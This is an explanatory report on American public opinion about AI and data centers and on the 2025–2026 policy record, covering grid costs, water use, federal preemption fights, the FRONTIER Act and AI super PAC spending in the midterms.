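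Dislike of AI is the hardest motive to isolate. The UVA National Security Institute thinks people are really judging the AI industry, while Ansolabehere thinks they judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects. The institute's surveys began in June 2026 and his was in November 2025, so both could be right if data centers became a symbol of AI in between. But Annenberg's respondents turned against data centers without becoming more negative about AI, and opponents in the Fox News poll of July put energy and water far above dislike of AI.

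### Whether data centers raise bills

A data center can raise or lower its neighbors' electricity bills. Much of a utility's cost is for plants and lines, which it must pay for no matter how much power it sells. Suppose these fixed costs are $100 million a year and the utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour must bring in 10 cents to cover them. A data center then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours.

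- If the grid has room to spare, the same $100 million is spread over more sales, and the charge falls to 8 cents.
- If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on new plants and lines and everyone shares the cost, the charge rises to 12 cents.
- If the data center pays the extra $50 million itself, everyone else still pays only 8 cents.

The dispute is therefore mostly about spare grid capacity and who pays to expand the grid. Garimella says there is no good evidence that prices rose significantly through 2024, which counts against claims that data centers had already driven up bills across the country. That is much weaker evidence about future prices, because a grid with room for the first few projects may not have room for the rest. Levy reports that five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centers in 2026.

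Another risk is that a utility builds lines for a data center that never opens, and its other customers have to pay for them. Many of the projects behind the requests to ERCOT will never open, because Texas could not plausibly build enough to supply five times its record demand. To cover this risk, Hochul's order proposes an insurance pool that developers might have to pay into.

Residents therefore have a stronger case when they say a project could raise their bills than when they say data centers already have. Abbott's instruction in June and New York's plan to make data centers pay more or supply their own power both address how regulators divide the cost, which is the right question.

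### Whether data centers use too much water

A data center's effect on water depends on its cooling system and the local supply, so no national figure can settle the argument over water. Evaporative cooling uses up water continuously. Closed-loop systems reuse it, and air cooling needs very little, but both tend to require more electricity. A developer who chooses either to address complaints about water can therefore worsen complaints about power.

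The ballot measure in Grove City, Ohio, requires voter approval for developments that use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. That is roughly the use of 1,700 typical American households, at about 300 gallons each. It might have little effect on a large city beside a lake but could matter a great deal in a dry county where farmers already compete for wells.

Many newer data centers recycle their water, as industry supporters say, but a particular project may not. For his audit, Abbott ordered regulators to ask every developer for its expected annual and peak water use, source of supply and cooling technology, which suggests that they did not already have all of this information. Without these figures, ranchers can't show that a project will drain their wells, and the state and the public can't easily check the developer's assurances.

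### The developers' reply

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, told the Associated Press that moratoriums could cost communities tax revenue and payments from technology companies. He added that data centers encourage investment in American manufacturing. President Trump said in August that if he were a mayor or governor, he would "absolutely want" a large data center for the jobs and taxes.

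The tax argument for data centers is strongest where a town has few alternatives, as in the case that led Mills to use her veto, and weaker where the state has given up much of the revenue. The public once agreed with developers about jobs. In Ansolabehere's survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents expected a data center to create long-term jobs, and about as many expected economic growth. People can expect both and still decide that the benefits aren't worth it, especially if much of the work ends when construction does.

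Companies have also begun to offer concessions. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for "clear rules". Researchers have tested which investments might win residents over, on the assumption that residents would accept a data center in return for enough benefits or under certain conditions. Many would. Companies would have little reason to negotiate if they thought the opposition came only from contempt for AI.

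### Hostile language or local costs

The local problems that data centers cause, or are expected to cause, explain the new laws better than hostile language does. Hochul and Abbott belong to opposing parties but named nearly the same problems. Politicians would cite bills and water even if they were responding to anger, since a governor is unlikely to give voters' hatred of AI as the reason for an order. The details of the laws are stronger evidence, because they set limits in megawatts, acres and gallons and demand guarantees in return for tax breaks. Someone who only wanted to punish AI companies would have no reason to care whether a data center used 20 megawatts or 50.

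The word "expected" matters because, as Ruddock notes, some Ohio towns had no project to stop and acted in response to what had happened to their neighbors. Their voters were reacting to accounts of the costs, and those accounts could have been exaggerated or angry. Anger also helps get people to attend weeknight hearings or collect signatures. Distrust of technology companies probably made residents less willing to accept promises about water and bills, and so turned some disputes over a project's terms into demands for a ban.

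But there is no good evidence that insults for AI contributed. None of the state orders or campaign names contains one, and politicians' hostile phrases were about buildings and companies. Brown, for example, called Senator Husted the face of data centers. The phrase could hurt Husted in 2026 because so many voters already had a reason to dislike data centers. Two years earlier, according to Levy, few people had heard of them, and the phrase would have puzzled most Ohioans.

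## The policy record: elections, lobbying and AI law

Public hostility has changed far fewer rules on AI itself than on data centers. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI. It had also not barred states from passing their own, although large technology companies and the White House had pushed for such a ban since 2025. Dislike of those companies may have helped defeat the first attempt. But Colorado weakened one of the best-known state AI laws in May 2026, when public opinion of AI was already poor.

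### The demand for regulation

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Majorities of Democrats (80%), independents (61%) and Republicans (58%) thought it had done too little. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey published the day before the election.

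People can want AI regulated without disliking it. In the summer survey, 63% of heavy AI users wanted more regulation, not far below the 71% of nonusers who did. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), which covers the spring survey, reports that 43% of people who expected AI to be very good for the country also wanted more regulation.

The demand for regulation hardly changed, from 65% in the spring to 68% in the summer, while opposition to data centers grew. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 of the respondents both times, which makes small changes easier to detect. Among them, the share who said there was "too little" regulation rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.1), while opposition to local data centers rose by 12.5 points (9.0 to 16.1). The demand for regulation may therefore have increased, but almost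 certainly by less than opposition to data centers.

Seb Wride, a pollster who surveyed 2,007 adults for the technology think tank ITIF (2026), believes opposition to data centers reflects "growing concern about AI in general." If he is right, a vote against a data center might also indicate support for stricter AI laws. The Annenberg figures give his view little support, because general concern did not grow over those months.

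Public demand for AI regulation also leaves open who should regulate. In the spring, 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states and 33% were unsure. Supporters of a single national standard can fairly cite this result, but people who want the federal government to lead may still object if it cancels state rules without replacing them.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

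Preemption is federal law or policy that overrides or blocks state law. In 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate commerce committee, put a 10-year ban on state regulation of AI into President Trump's budget bill. Microsoft and Meta made the ban a top priority, and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

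The opposition was unusually broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that the ban would undermine state laws on children's safety and consumer privacy. According to Inside Privacy, she then agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt certain laws, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell led an amendment to remove the ban.

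The Senate adopted that amendment by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Cruz himself voted for it. Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed Trump's wider budget bill, cast the only vote against it, PBS notes.

Some politicians appealed to resentment of technology companies. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, said Congress would not "pad the pockets of Big Tech billionaires" (Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025)). Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!", according to The Markup (2025). But Axios (2025) reports more practical objections from Republican senators. Some thought their states already had valuable AI rules, and some feared that the ban on state AI laws would put popular internet grants at risk. A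 senator could vote against the ban for either reason without pressure from angry voters.

The margin also exaggerates how firm the opposition was. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived," according to Virginia Business. Supporters gain little by voting for a provision that is sure to fail, and at least one supporter, Cruz, did not vote for this one.

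The date of the vote makes recent hostility an even weaker explanation. Gallup found that fewer Americans viewed AI negatively in 2025 than in 2023 or 2026. The insult "clanker" had barely begun to spread at the time of the vote, and Senator Gallego's post about call centers came four weeks later. The newer insults can't have influenced the result, though older distrust of technology companies may have.

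### From the executive order to December 2026

Republicans in Congress were promoting preemption again by November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On December 11, Trump issued an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Because a president can't repeal a state law, the order told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds.

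Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the next stages of the dispute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. A policy statement gives an agency's interpretation of the law, which a court can reject. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected at every stage.

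| Step | Who objected | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Senate ban, mid-2025 | Governors, attorneys general, senators of both parties | Children's safety, privacy, existing state laws, internet grants, Big Tech's power |
| Executive order, December 2025 | EPIC | The president has no authority to eliminate state laws |
| White House framework, March 2026 | EPIC | Too little protection from dangerous AI |
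| House draft bill, June 2026 | An AI safety group | Too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI |
| FTC proposal, July 2026 | EPIC | The agency has no authority to preempt state law |

After the Senate vote, these opponents argued about legal authority and weak safeguards rather than appealing to public anger, partly because the best-documented opponent is a group of litigators. A state legislator facing reelection might have made a more populist argument.

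The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for limits on the states. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it would have required developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety information and report serious incidents, and it would have protected whistleblowers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's reception.

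In July the two representatives introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House sent the bill to committee on July 23. The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set terms for their own purchases. The federal government would gain the power to restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

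On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan called for "floor preemption," in which federal law sets a minimum and the strictest state laws, which the industry most wants to remove, stay in force. For example, if federal law gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, a state could keep a three-day limit, but the federal limit would replace another state's 30-day limit. If federal law set a ceiling as well, the 15-day limit would apply in every state.

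The FRONTIER Act had not passed by early December 2026, and it will expire with the current Congress in January unless it does. Democrats will then control which bills reach a vote, but Trump can veto any that pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

### Counting state AI laws

Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force in July 2025, and nearly 1,000 more proposals were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. These figures can't be used to calculate the share of bills that pass, because the laws had accumulated over several years and the count of proposals covers only those pending at the time.

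Bill introductions are a poor measure of change because legislators can introduce a bill with little effort, often to show voters that they are acting. Legislatures may also count the same proposal twice, once in each chamber. If states introduced 400 AI bills one year and enacted 40, then introduced 1,000 the next year and enacted 50, introductions would rise by 150% but new laws by only 25%. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but none had become a general AI law.

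Even a count of enacted laws can overstate the growth of regulation, because a new law may be weaker than the one it replaces. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it, and the legislature rewrote it before any court had ruled. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

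Illinois took the opposite approach in 2026, when its legislature passed a safety bill for the most advanced models. Public opinion of AI was poor across the country at the time, so opinion alone can't explain why one state loosened its rules while another tightened them.

### What the super PACs spent

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, takes this total from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, and explains that most of the money came from two rival networks:

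- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides those of the states. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor.

Part of the industry's spending therefore opposed the rest. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

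Some headlines give a much larger total because they include cryptocurrency companies. The $250 million in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers both industries, and crypto groups accounted for more than $170 million of it, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The figures may still rise because the last full reports before the election ran only to October 14 (Cameron, 2026, *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*).

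White's account makes it possible to separate the AI money in the competitive races decided by the morning after the election.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | About $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
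| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |
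| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Rutinel won |

Seven of the eight Republicans with AI money behind them lost. Republicans did badly nearly everywhere that year, including some whom AI groups had ignored, so these losses are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for that support. Both AI networks also backed losing candidates. Public First, which favors stricter rules, had supported Marques, who lost.

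South Carolina offers the best evidence of a backlash against AI. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won a seat that Republicans had held for decades. Stan puts the AI money behind Graham at $4.8 million, somewhat more than White does. The nickname may have helped Andrews, but it attacked Graham over data centers, so it shows little about what voters wanted from AI law.

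### The primary in New York's 12th District

The most expensive AI fight of the year was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Sledge's analysis of election filings gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

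Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future could call this a success, since it had set out to stop Bores and he lost. Other legislators might now hesitate to put their names on an AI bill. But Bores had almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so money alone can't explain his defeat. The district also chose someone with similar views on AI, so the industry removed an opponent without gaining an ally. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes comments Bores made to The Intercept, in which he said that all this money had drawn attention to AI. A losing candidate has an obvious reason to find some good in the result, but an $8 million campaign against an AI law's author almost certainly drew some attention to the law.

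The result is also weak evidence about public hostility. Voters who disliked AI companies could choose Bores or Lasher, and their preference between the two may have depended on housing, experience or endorsements.

Afterwards the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate power, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." The retreat is consistent with his explanation, but the networks may also have been following a cheaper strategy of building goodwill with candidates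 who were going to win anyway.

### Why win rates do not measure influence

A super PAC can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who don't need help. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50% chance. If its money has no effect, it should expect 43 winners out of 50, or 86%. If its money raises the chances of the 10 weaker candidates to 60%, it should expect 44 winners, or 88%. Even a large effect in every close race would therefore raise its win rate by only two points.

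White calls this kind of spending a "back the winners" strategy. In 2024, a crypto advocacy group endorsed 39 candidates, 32 of whom already had at least a 75% chance of winning. Such support can still buy goodwill, because a safe incumbent may remember an unnecessary $200,000 when a bill comes up.

Low win rates are equally hard to interpret. A group that supports only close contests in a bad year for its party will lose most of them, even if it made each one closer. The threat of spending can also work without an election, if a legislator drops a bill to avoid being targeted as Bores was. The best evidence of influence would be whether legislators who faced AI spending, or feared it, later became less likely to sponsor AI bills than similar colleagues who did neither.

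### How the industry answers its critics

People on the industry's side use hostile language too. Sriram Krishnan, for example, blamed "doomers" for the attack on Altman's home. Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation, and very few of them belong to any campaign, but others on that side dismiss the public's fear as "manufactured panic."

A more serious accusation is "regulatory capture", the economists' term for a regulator serving the industry it is supposed to control. In October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing capture through "fear-mongering" and blamed the company for what he saw as a frenzy of state regulation. A rich company can afford to comply with rules that might ruin a small competitor, so he had a point about incentives, but this doesn't show that a particular rule is bad. Leading the Future's donors also stand to gain from the policy they are paying to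 promote, and Markey made much the same accusation against supporters of the 2025 ban.

Cruz tried to make opposition to that ban look left-wing. He said that those who "hated the moratorium" included China, California's Democratic governor and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted "woke AI." PBS pointed out that he didn't mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had also opposed the ban.

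In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future combined the same tactic with praise for AI. It paid for an ad that promoted the technology and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit." The ad supported Marshall, who lost, but $81,000 in spending is too little to test the message in a statewide race. In experiments, articles in favor of AI have moved opinion less than articles against it, which suggests that improving its image would be difficult. But the ad could work without making anyone like AI, by connecting regulation with politicians whom Republican voters already dislike.

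### Whether anger produces bad law

AI changes quickly, and state legislatures often meet for only a few months a year. The industry warns that legislators responding to public anger may therefore write broad rules in a hurry, and that national companies must then comply with up to 50 versions. A large company can hire lawyers for this, but a small one may give up on some states or on the product.

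Conflicting state rules do impose costs, but public hostility doesn't cause the conflict. Legislatures could set different reporting deadlines without it. Critics who say anger leads to hasty laws need an example of a law that anger made worse. Colorado's AI act, which the state replaced within two years, is the obvious candidate, but it passed in 2024, before the recent rise in hostility, and Polis voiced reservations when he signed it. The state may have replaced the act because it was unworkable, or because lawsuits and lobbying pressured the legislature into it.

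Critics of the industry reply that legislators rarely confront wealthy companies unless voters are angry. Claypool explains the super PACs' retreat in a similar way. But most Americans wanted more regulation throughout 2026, and Congress still passed no general AI law. Anger may have been necessary for the local bans on data centers, but in Washington it has so far done more to block proposals than to pass laws. The objections to the June draft suggest that it is easier to unite people against a ban on state laws than behind a particular federal bill.

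### When opinion moves policy

Political scientists disagree about how much governments follow public opinion, but agree that opinion matters more on some issues than on others. Paul Burstein's 2003 review of earlier studies, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases tested, and that the effect was stronger when an issue was salient. Politicians have little to fear from voters who want a law but won't base their vote on it.

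AI is becoming a more important political issue for Americans, though from a low level. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% of Americans named it as a policy priority in September 2026, more than double the share in December 2025 but far behind the cost of living. Jain's poll, which asked for only two issues, found 6%. In a town, a data center can be the most important issue for months, which helps explain why councils gave way while Congress didn't. A council can also satisfy a data center's opponents by refusing one permit, whereas Congress has to decide what counts as a dangerous model and who should inspect it.

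Organized groups have more influence on policy when few voters are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argues that business does best on technical issues the public doesn't follow closely, where politicians depend on its expertise, and loses this advantage when public interest grows. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page went further in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Using 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies, they found that wealthy people and business groups had considerable influence on the outcome, while average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that rich and average Americans agree on most policies, which makes their separate influence hard to measure.

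Microsoft and Meta lost in July 2025, although on this view they should have won. Their opponents were also organized, and governors and attorneys general had a particular reason to fight because the ban would have taken away some of their power. Public distrust of technology companies made it safe for Republicans to join the opposition, but we can't tell from one vote whether it did more than that. In 2026 a split within the industry weakened it further, since legislators who wanted stricter rules could count on money from Public First.

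Party leaders can also change what voters want. In *Follow the Leader?*, Gabriel Lenz (2012) found that people often adopt the policy positions of politicians they already support. By that reasoning, Trump's campaign against state AI laws should have made Republicans less interested in regulation. Annenberg's surveys show no sign of this. The share of Republicans who said the government had done too little was 53% in the spring and 58% in the summer, a difference that could be due to chance. But both surveys came after his executive order, so they could have missed an earlier drop.

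Voters may not have heard clear cues yet. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues. Democrats and Republicans differed least on AI regulation, but the gap was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. Boudreau found that many Americans trusted neither party to handle AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg center, sees "real potential rewards to either party" if it can persuade the public that it has the right approach.

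That could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. If they make AI regulation a party cause and Trump attacks it, Lenz's findings suggest that Republican voters will begin to turn against it. The issue would then become more important to voters, but they would agree on it less. Democrats would have more reason to pass a bill but would struggle more to get the Republican votes needed to override a veto.
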